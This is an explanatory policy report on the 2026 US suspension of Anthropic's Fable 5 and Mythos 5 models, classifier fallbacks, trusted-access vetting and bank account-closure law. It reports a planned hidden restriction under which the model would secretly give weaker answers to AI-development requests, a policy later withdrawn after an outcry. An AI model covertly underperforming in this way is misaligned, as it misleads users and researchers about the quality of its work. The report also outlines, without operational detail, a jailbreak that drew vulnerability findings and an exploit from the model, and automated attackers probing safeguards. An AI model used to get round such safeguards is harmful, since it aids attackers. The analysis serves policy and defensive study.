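Business customers were a harder problem. Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies might have to keep foreign nationals from reaching the models indirectly, through internal tools or automated software. For a homework app built on Fable 5, for example, someone would have had to find out the nationality of 40,000 pupils Anthropic had never dealt with.

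### The return of the models

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. The list contained over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

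For a few days, Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was available while Fable 5 was not. This makes sense if the government trusted the approved organisations more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, but it also flags more harmless requests.

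### Anthropic's test of other models

Anthropic's main defence was that Fable 5 had revealed nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. Amazon's researchers had got the model to find several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the same work to older and rival models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

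Kimi K2.7 matters most here because it is an open-weight model that no government can recall. Its developer, Moonshot AI, is one of the three Chinese companies that Anthropic accused in February of copying Claude.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it wanted its products back and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also didn't say in its announcement how many attempts each model needed, which matters because a model that succeeds once in 50 tries is a worse substitute than one that succeeds every time. But others also thought the reported abilities were ordinary. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Johnson's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* describes the abilities in the report as not cutting-edge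 "by all accounts".

CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined Fable 5's safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Their reported agreement concerns the safeguards, so it doesn't confirm the test of other models. CAISI may not have been free to publish its own assessment. Shortly before Fable 5's release, officials had reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

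### What the shutdown could have prevented

The value of removing a model depends on what attackers would use instead. Suppose 1,000 hackers use a jailbroken Fable 5 and 200 of them break into a company. If 200 would also have succeeded with Kimi K2.7, removing Fable 5 prevents no break-ins. If only 50 would have succeeded, removing it prevents 150.

Anthropic's test suggests that the jailbreak Amazon found was close to the first case, but the government's view was closer to the second. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. If one jailbreak got past Fable 5's safeguards, a better one might give attackers the full abilities behind them. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, so attackers could not then have gotten equal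 help from another model.

Both sides could therefore be right, because Anthropic tested what one jailbreak had produced and the government was worried about what the next one might produce. No tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. If the chance of a universal jailbreak appearing during the 18 days was 2 per cent, the shutdown would have prevented an average of three break-ins in the second case. That is a small benefit for cutting off hundreds of millions of people, but the shutdown could still be worthwhile if a single attack might disable a bank or a power grid.

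The argument for switching off Mythos 5 is different. It had no equal substitute, but its users were selected organisations that mostly wanted to fix their own software. Removing it would have harmed defenders more than attackers, unless some members of Project Glasswing were themselves a risk. Officials had suspected one member, a South Korean telecommunications company, of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that, some weeks before the shutdown, Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm at the government's request. Cutting off one suspect organisation would have been a much narrower response than shutting down the model.

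### Costs to customers and foreign institutions

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). That claim seems exaggerated, since Fable 5 had been available for less than four days and Legion could still use the older Claude models. The small firm may still have fallen behind its competitors, and it had also paid for a lawsuit by the time Lutnick lifted the controls.

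Switching to an older model also takes work. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every piece of software that used the suspended models and to check whether a replacement complied with their contracts and data rules. Larger companies may have hundreds of connections to the models, some in products bought from other suppliers.

Some of the organisations that lost access were trying to make AI safer. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing the models when the order took effect, according to The Next Web. The order was meant to reduce the danger from jailbreaks, but it stopped this testing by one of the leading groups that look for them. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the EU had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos and lost it within days of Anthropic's offer.

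The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5, according to Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026). Carns did not describe harm to any particular patient or project, and a model that had been public for three days was unlikely to be essential to a hospital. The political shock came mainly from learning that Washington could cut off access. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called this power a "kill switch" and urged Europe to become more independent.

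### Whether customers moved to other suppliers

The order pushed foreign banks to look for additional AI providers because they feared losing access again without warning, according to *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*. Rising costs were another reason.

The evidence that users actually switched models is weaker. By mid-July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before the shutdown. Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* says that MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model, became the third most popular model among its users on OpenRouter after the shutdown. Kilo, which sells access to such models, gives no earlier ranking, so its figure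 can't show that the shutdown caused the change.

Many European companies had no obvious alternative. In *‘This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be’* (Birchall, 2026), Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, said that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously. Europe's best-known AI company, Mistral, still trailed its American rivals. Warner recommended gradually reducing the most important dependencies, because complete independence would be too expensive. Keeping a second American provider ready can also protect a company, but not if the US government restricts both. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers.

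### How this differs from a bank leaving a market

Responsibility for the shutdown was much clearer than it was when Barclays chose to drop most of its money transfer customers, which the British government called a private commercial matter. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers, and a member of the US cabinet stopped it. Legion could sue the government, and members of Congress questioned the new use of export powers in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Lutnick could reverse the order with a single letter. The Somali transfer firms had nobody comparable to persuade, because each bank had made its own decision and officials said they couldn't order banks to reopen accounts.

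Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic also cut off Americans because it could not tell the two groups apart and feared penalties for mistakes. A bank that can't see who sent each payment through a money transfer firm may drop the whole firm for the same reason. Banks usually have months to consider better checks, while Anthropic had a few hours. With more time, it might have kept serving Americans, but foreign nationals would still have lost access.

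### The power to halt a release

Anthropic's own decisions support giving governments this power. The company had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for the public, and the Center for AI Safety points out that a version with easily bypassed safeguards could therefore present the same danger. A company that profits from a model also has a reason to play down its flaws, and the government may know about threats it can't discuss. Senator Mark Warner, who criticized the administration's handling of the case, told CyberScoop that export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified.

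On the day of the order, Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Lutnick's order fell well short of this. His department did not publish the order, and Anthropic said officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

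Anthropic later proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

The first criterion takes displacement into account. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on it if Anthropic's test was sound. It might score higher for ease, because Anthropic says the technique was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic is drafting the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. These partners have the expertise, but several also sell AI models and would benefit from a high threshold for intervention.

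Louise Marie Hurel, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, makes a broader criticism in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. She accepts that powerful models raise security concerns and sees reasonable arguments for giving some users more access than others. But she objects that a few officials and companies decide who gets access, without published criteria or a way for excluded users to challenge the result. An executive order of 2 June had asked companies to show certain models to the US government before anyone else, and the threshold for which models it covered was classified. The EU's AI Office can demand access to models, but a published law sets out its powers.

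Hurel expects such restrictions to push other countries towards open-weight and Chinese models. She also warns that the government can more easily pressure companies that negotiate with it one by one. She thinks a company has little leverage to refuse when it has just been labelled a "supply-chain risk", as Anthropic was earlier in 2026 during a dispute with the Pentagon. She wants governments and companies to agree on published standards for who qualifies as a trusted partner and what triggers a review.

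Hurel acknowledges that standards take time to write and suggests starting with minimum rules on disclosure. The government may also need to halt a release faster than any full review would allow. One compromise would be to let it stop a release for a few days on limited evidence, then require it to show that evidence to an independent body or let the model return. In June the government had no such deadline, and the talks took 18 days.

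## Blocking requests and vetting users instead of closing accounts

The government's order of June 2026 took Fable 5 away from everyone because of what a few people might do with it. Anthropic had built a much narrower restriction into the model. When a request looks dangerous, a weaker model answers it and the account stays open. People whose lawful work keeps triggering these safeguards can sometimes apply to have them relaxed. Such schemes, usually called trusted access, give vetted users capabilities that other customers don't get.

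### How Fable 5 hands over a request

At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a classifier fired, Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and tells the user when it happens. A student whose question about how a virus enters a cell triggers a classifier still gets an answer, though it may be a worse one.

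Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made this "safety margin" much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more disguised attacks. It also limits what a small jailbreak can achieve, because someone who gets just past the boundary will usually reach only low-risk material. Another reason for the wide margin was to avoid delaying the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that waiting for more precise classifiers would have held it back by weeks or months.

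An illustrative calculation shows why blocking harmless requests can be reasonable. Suppose a weaker answer costs a lawful user $5 in lost time, while a dangerous answer would cause $10,000 of damage on average. If $p$ is the chance that a flagged request is dangerous, the provider should block it when

$$10{,}000\,p > 5\,(1-p)$$

That is true whenever $p$ is above about 1 in 2,000. If the provider instead closed the account, costing a lawful user $500, $p$ would have to be above 1 in 21. A provider can therefore act on much weaker suspicion when its response is mild.

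Early tests of the safeguards were encouraging. Anthropic reported that one outside partner tried harmful single requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and that Fable 5 complied with none of them. Testers in a bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the weaker model that handles it instead can't give the same help. The classifier that Anthropic added when Fable 5 returned in July blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. But in Anthropic's test, Opus 4.8 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* says that Opus also blocks some requests, such as those to exploit vulnerabilities.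 Unless those blocks caught the requests, the new classifier probably did little to stop attackers from using this technique. It also wrongly blocks more requests from programmers doing routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic didn't say how many.

### What the published rates count

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This figure includes requests Anthropic was right to block, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also counts sessions rather than requests, so if a programmer sends 50 requests in a session and gets one fallback, the session counts as affected even though Fable 5 answered the other 49.

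An average over all users also hides which users are most affected. If biologists accounted for 1 per cent of sessions and had a fallback in every one, they would add only one percentage point to the overall fallback rate. Something close to this happened when Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic expected the block to frustrate biologists, but went ahead because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash over the rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions but attributed it to AI researchers, so the people who complain most publicly about a restriction may not be the ones it affects most.

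On 7 August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Staff rewrote the rules on restricted content, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's testing, the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and ordinary study questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional drug development.

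Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, later described the 85 per cent differently, as the fall in blocks on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 60 of every 100 fallbacks had concerned such requests and 40 had concerned research, an 85 per cent fall in the 60 would leave 9 of those plus the 40 research fallbacks. The total would drop from 100 to 49, a reduction of only about half. Anthropic published no absolute rate before or after the change, so readers can't tell how often biologists still lose access to the stronger model.

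The security safeguards on Fable 5.1 also intervened about 60 per cent less often in each Claude Code session, on average. This was partly because Anthropic now lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, which it used to block on purpose. It does not let the model write exploits for them. Three months after the shutdown, Anthropic was therefore offering everyone most of what Amazon's jailbreak had unlocked. Anthropic said the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

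### Restrictions that users can't see

Anthropic's technical documentation for Fable 5 said the company would identify requests aimed at developing advanced language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. Two days after the launch, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and promised to make the restriction visible. Flagged requests would fall back openly to Opus 4.8, and API customers would get a reason.

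Anthropic had a serious argument for hiding the restriction. When a block is visible, an attacker can reword the request until it gets through. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an automated attacker has 400 turns to do this, and it starts again or goes back whenever the safeguards block it. A visible classifier therefore has to withstand repeated probing, and building one takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden restriction more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

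Users can't check that last claim, because they don't know when they have been restricted. A university engineer might ask Fable 5 why her small language model has stopped improving. If she sees that Opus 4.8 has taken over, she can try another provider within minutes, but if she gets a deliberately poor answer under Fable 5's name, she may spend days following bad advice. She would then be in the same position as customers of the resellers that sold a cheap model as an expensive one, except that the real provider would be responsible. A researcher measuring Fable 5's abilities would also unknowingly publish results for a weakened model.

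Secrecy also deprives the provider of complaints that would reveal its mistakes, because users can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. The provider could reduce this problem by having outsiders audit a sample of the hidden interventions, but a lawful user would still learn too late that an answer was bad. A better compromise is to tell users that a safeguard has intervened but withhold the details that would help someone get around it. Willison went further and wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction.

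### Vetting people who work in security

A classifier can detect a request to break into a server, but it can't determine whether the server's owner has hired the person asking. Trusted access provides that information by vetting users.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026 with automated identity checks. It later added levels for people who provide further proof that they defend computer systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In June the programme offered two levels above ordinary access. One relaxed GPT-5.5's safeguards for tasks such as analysing malware and checking whether a patch works. The other gave access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised break-in tests.

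Applicants to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do. OpenAI also weighs the risk and how much the applicant can strengthen security more widely. Members can test other people's systems only with explicit permission, and they can't pass their access on to customers. If a safeguard still blocks clearly defensive work, they can send support staff the message, the time and a short description of the task. The help page doesn't include a way to contest a rejected application.

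At first, Anthropic chose its partners itself. Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. By early June it had grown to more than 200 companies and governments. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for places, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier version of its Cyber Verification Program and moved Glasswing's members into the top tier, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

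| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
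| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, longer at present | None |

Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* go through the company's usual identity check, and organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Members must use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys at least every seven days. These rules matter because anyone who stole a member's key would also get the relaxed safeguards. Every tier still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and attacks that cause physical damage.

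In July Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and it offered an appeal form. By December it was advising rejected applicants to try again after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. In the meantime they keep access to the ordinary models and any lower tier they qualify for, so a mistaken rejection harms them much less than a mistaken ban would.

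Neither company has published a count of its members. In April, OpenAI announced plans to expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders*). In May, the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) described the first group in Anthropic's programme as tiny and named three companies, though others may have joined without announcing it. Without the numbers of applications and rejections, outsiders can't judge whether vetting excludes many honest people.

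### Two proposals for sensitive answers

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) set out a more general version of trusted access before these programmes existed. "Dual-use" knowledge can serve both lawful and harmful ends. In one of the paper's examples, a vaccine researcher might need to know which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise, but so might someone trying to make a virus harder for the body to detect. An attacker can also split a plainly dangerous question into several innocent-looking ones.

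Under his proposal, a provider would sort sensitive answers into categories and require more proof for the riskier ones. In biology, anyone could read basic facts, users who passed an identity check could get gene-editing protocols, and users with a biosafety certificate could get the answer about viral surfaces. He estimates that each user's identity check would cost under $2, paid once.

Existing classifiers could sort requests, but Wybitul also suggests building the sorting into the model. Developers would remove virology knowledge from the main model and train a separate module to hold it. When a question activated the module, other software would check the user's credentials and block the answer if the user had none. An attacker who kept the module from activating would lose access to the knowledge inside it. Nobody has tested this design for this purpose.

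Wybitul argues that where a provider already refuses a request, offering verification can only help, because it gives lawful users an option they didn't have. This holds if the provider's blocks otherwise stay the same. But once professionals can get access through verification, the provider has less reason to narrow the blocks for everyone else, and people who can't get verified could be worse off.

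The burden on users is more obvious when verification is required for answers that are now freely available. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. This can't be compared directly with Fable 5's 5 per cent, which is a share of sessions. If each session had ten queries and those about pathogens were spread at random, about 8 per cent of sessions would contain at least one. In practice, these queries would cluster in the sessions of biologists, who would face the check constantly.

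Feldman, Feldman and Antón (2026) borrow more directly from banking, proposing a three-tier know-your-customer scheme for AI tools that design proteins. Research institutions would vet their own staff and vouch for them. Software would compare each design with known biological sequences and predict what the protein would do. The provider would also watch for behaviour that doesn't fit a user's declared research. They want several layers because screening designs alone would miss new threats, as predicting what a new protein will do is still unreliable. They say institutions could start at once, without new laws.

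### Applicants without an institution

A university that vouches for a researcher takes on responsibility for her, so it would weigh the benefit against the risk, much as a correspondent bank does. Vouching for a professor with large grants benefits it somewhat. It gains little from vouching for a visiting student or a former employee, but could share the blame if either misused the tool. A cautious university would refuse them, and an independent biologist would have nobody to ask. Wybitul recognises a related problem, that some certificates don't exist in every country, and suggests that providers review such cases by hand.

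The biology programmes do rely on institutions. OpenAI limits its special access for life sciences to "select institutions" that have service agreements with it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government, and by November researchers could apply.

Small firms have a better chance in cybersecurity. A testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with one recent credit for finding a published vulnerability. Without that or another accepted credential, it needs at least a year of business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent client work. A two-person firm could meet these requirements, but a newly registered one couldn't.

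Someone who tests clients' systems on her own has a harder time getting access. Anthropic lets individuals apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't include break-in tests, and it treats work for clients as a separate use that needs further approval. If she registers a company, it still has only one tester. She may get access by finding a vulnerability and having it credited to her firm, but until then she lacks a tool that larger competitors can use.

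Other obstacles are beyond an applicant's control. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons for refusal that include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that it could be forced to share access. A careful security firm in a country with intrusive laws can obtain certificates but can't change those laws, just as a Somali money transfer firm couldn't answer a bank's objection to Somalia. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It has at least published these reasons, which many banks never did when they dropped customers.

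### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Harm it can stop | Cost of a mistake | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a request | One dangerous answer, unless the user rewords it or asks another model | One missing answer | Easy if the user is told |
| Downgrading to a weaker model | Only what the stronger model could have added | One weaker answer | Easy if visible, almost impossible if hidden |
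| Slowing an account | Misuse that needs many requests | Delay, mostly for heavy users | Easy, since a limit can expire by itself |
| Vetting | Misuse by people who can't or won't prove who they are | A lawful applicant has only the ordinary model | Days or weeks, with a new application |
| Banning | All use of the account, until the user returns | Loss of the account and perhaps saved work | Difficult, through an appeal |

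Slowing accounts would be most useful against copying models. If Anthropic had limited each account to 100 messages, the three Chinese companies it accused in February would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of about 24,000 to send their 16 million messages. Many honest customers would hit the same limit within days, so a provider might apply it only to new accounts that look suspicious.

Mild measures can still be expensive when they affect many people. In the invented service with a known error rate, the detector flagged 499,500 lawful users, and 24,975 of them lost their accounts after careful review. At $500 each, those bans would cost lawful users about $12.5 million. Giving every flagged lawful user one weaker answer instead, at $5 each, would cost them about $2.5 million. The two totals would be equal if each person received five weaker answers, and a biologist could receive that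 many in a morning. Vetting is most valuable for people like her, because one successful application could spare her hundreds of weaker answers.

Checking requests also reduces users' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It has since developed a system that lets eligible companies store the data themselves.

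None of the milder measures replaces a ban when the danger comes from the person rather than from any single answer. A scam worker's translation requests look like anyone else's, so a classifier that checked them one at a time would let them all through. If Fable 5 had passed Van Rootselaar's descriptions of shootings to a weaker model, she would still have been dangerous, and the police would still not have known.

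## Legal protections when a bank or an AI provider closes an account

People banned by an AI provider usually have little legal power to contest the decision. Bank customers have gained more protection since banks began closing the accounts of whole industries, but most of it covers how a bank closes an account, and the bank usually still decides whether to close it.

### Britain's 90-day rule

British payment law used to let a bank end an open-ended contract with two months' notice and no explanation. Some customers got less notice, partly because the rules were ambiguous, according to HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025).

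*The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (HM Treasury, 2025) introduced stricter rules from 28 April 2026. A bank must give at least 90 days' notice and an explanation "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision. A letter saying only that an account falls outside the bank's "risk appetite" would probably not meet that standard. The bank must also tell the customer how to complain and whether they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between financial firms and their customers.

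The rules cover only contracts made on or after the start date, as Regulation Tomorrow's *In a nutshell new termination provisions for PSR contracts* (2026) confirms. Someone who opened an account in 2015 still gets two months' notice and has no right to a reason. Larger businesses can also agree to waive the new rights.

A bank doesn't have to give any notice, or therefore any reason, if:

- it can't complete the identity checks that money-laundering law requires
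- it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has used or will use the account for a serious crime
- it reasonably believes that the customer is probably committing an offence while supplying goods or services, and is using the account to do so
- immigration law, a regulator or a minister requires the closure

If the customer abused the bank's staff or gave false information when applying, the bank can close the account without the 90 days' notice, but it must still explain why.

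An earlier draft of the rules would have required a bank to reasonably believe that a serious crime was involved. Financial firms objected that this test was too hard to meet, and the Treasury lowered it to suspicion, but the suspicion has to concern the particular customer's account. Barclays had no specific concerns about the transfer firms that took it to court in 2013. Under the new rules, it could still have left the market, but it would have had to give them 90 days' notice and a proper explanation.

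It is too early to tell whether the rules have reduced closures, and the Treasury didn't list fewer closures among the benefits it expected. It predicted a better experience for customers and a "minor to negligible" boost to economic confidence, at a cost to payment firms of £76.1 million over ten years.

### The US order on fair banking

In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". According to the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal (2026), it told regulators to stop banks from refusing customers because of their political or religious beliefs or lawful business activities. Banks were to judge each customer on objective risk, and regulators were to review past closures and punish unlawful ones.

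Regulators first addressed "reputation risk", the danger that a customer's bad reputation will hurt the bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, removed the term from its guidance in September 2025. In December it reported that large banks had policies that included reputational or values-based criteria.

In April 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) became the first agencies to finish a rule on regulators' use of reputation risk. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). The OCC and FDIC may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk, according to OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026). OCC (2026) announced that they also may not encourage a bank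 to close accounts because of customers' beliefs or constitutionally protected speech, or solely because a lawful business is politically unpopular.

The rule restrains regulators, so it doesn't give customers a right to notice, a reason or an appeal. The order itself puts more direct pressure on banks, because they could be fined for past closures. When the rule came out, the OCC was still examining complaints about the largest national banks.

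These protections probably help a gun shop more than a Somali money transfer firm, whose bank can still cite the risk of money laundering. But the consultants Alvarez & Marsal expect one change that could help both. Many banks have a "three strikes" policy, under which they drop a customer after repeated suspicious activity reports, and the consultants doubt that such policies will still satisfy regulators. It is unknown whether fewer customers have lost accounts since the order.

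Critics say the order serves Trump's political ends. Two days before signing it, he complained on CNBC that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America had turned away his deposits. The order's focus on political and religious belief differs from the Treasury's 2023 strategy, which concentrated on money transfer firms, charities and foreign banks. But the April rule applies to beliefs of every kind, and it would also stop a later administration from pressing banks to drop conservative groups.

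Banks deny closing accounts over politics and say that secrecy laws often prevent them from explaining a closure. The law forbids them to reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report. The underlying facts are not secret, so a bank could tell a shop that it doesn't understand where the shop's cash deposits come from. But if a bank explained every closure except those that followed a report, a customer who got no explanation could infer that the bank had filed one. This is a good argument for vague letters, although customers who don't know what the bank suspects can't offer an innocent explanation. The British exceptions have a similar weakness, since a customer who gets no notice can guess that the bank suspects a crime.

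No such law stops an AI provider from explaining an ordinary ban. It withholds details mainly because they could help someone misusing the model avoid detection next time.

### European and global rules

The EU's Payment Accounts Directive of 2014 gives anyone legally living in the EU, including asylum seekers and people without a fixed address, the right to a basic bank account. The bank can close the account only on certain grounds, such as deliberate illegal use or two years without a transaction. A bank must refuse an applicant if opening the account would break money-laundering law, and it can withhold the reason if disclosure would undermine that law or national security.

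Britain kept a similar right after leaving the EU. According to HM Treasury, banks it designates must offer eligible consumers a basic account, and the law sets out when they may refuse or close one. The EU and British rules cover only consumers, so they would not have helped the transfer firms. France also lets a business that has been refused an account ask the central bank to choose a bank that must give it one.

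*‘De-Risking’, De-Banking and Denials of Bank Services* lists the European Banking Authority among the regulators that have issued guidance against unnecessary de-risking. Under the Authority's 2023 guidelines, banks should consider closer monitoring or a more limited service before they reject or drop a customer. They must also record their reasons and be ready to show them to their supervisor, so the supervisor can check a decision that the customer knows little about.

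In February 2025, FATF changed its global standards to encourage simpler checks on low-risk customers (FATF, 2025). One change replaced the word "commensurate" with "proportionate", according to Comsure's *FATF’s 2025 implementation of revisions to the FATF Standards* (2025). Customers benefit only if their government adopts the simpler checks and their bank uses them, but some South African banks had declined to. The revisions do not give customers a right to an explanation when a bank closes their account.

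It may have more effect through the FATF's reviews of whole countries. CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized* says the accompanying guidance reminds reviewers that bringing people into regulated banking also helps fight crime. If reviewers stop penalising countries for simpler checks, banks there may feel safer using them. As in Britain and the United States, there is no good evidence yet that closures have fallen.

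### What AI providers promise

An AI customer's protection depends mostly on the contract. The British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) acknowledges that users can sue for breach of contract if a ban violates the terms. To win, the user would have to show that Anthropic had no valid ground for the ban, which is hard to do without knowing Anthropic's reason.

Payments are non-refundable unless the terms or the law provide for a refund, so wrongly banned subscribers may have to rely on consumer law to recover what they paid for the unused part of a subscription. Getting data back is easier. Anthropic may restrict the data export it offers to banned users, but European and British data-protection law still entitles people to a copy of their personal data, with some exceptions.

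OpenAI says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons, and it warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to further action. In its usage policies, it promises to "work to make things right" after a mistake, but the policies set no deadline or standard for appeals, according to ConductAtlas' *Access Termination and Appeals Process*. In an older version of its *Business Terms*, OpenAI promised to make reasonable efforts to let a business fix a problem before a suspension. Anthropic's current commercial terms don't include that promise.

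### Which AI services the EU's rules reach

The EU's Digital Services Act gives some users protections beyond those in their contracts. Hosting services, which store information for their users, must explain their moderation decisions, and online platforms must also submit these explanations to a public database, according to the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The duty to explain also covers account suspensions. Platforms must also have a complaints system that doesn't rely on software alone, and users can take disputes to an outside body.

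The act defines a platform as a hosting service that also makes its users' content available to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't fit that definition well, but a public catalogue of customised chatbots might.

The companies' own reports partly show which services they treat as covered by the act. OpenAI's lists ChatGPT, its search feature, its catalogue of customised chatbots, its developer forum and the video tool Sora, but not the API. Anthropic's overview for May to December 2025 covers "some aspects" of Claude.ai without specifying them. It mentions blocking illegal links through an outside search company, which suggests that web search is one. The overview contains no counts of bans or complaints, which Anthropic files separately in the EU's standard templates. Because neither company's report lists the API, a business that uses it to reach their models can't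 count on the act's protection.

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, its first such designation of an AI chatbot (Hajdari, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search feature had about 185.6 million, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Anthropic said in late 2025 that it was well below the threshold.

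OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing risks to society, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. These duties will do little for a banned user, because the Digital Services Act's complaint rules apply to platforms and the Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine.

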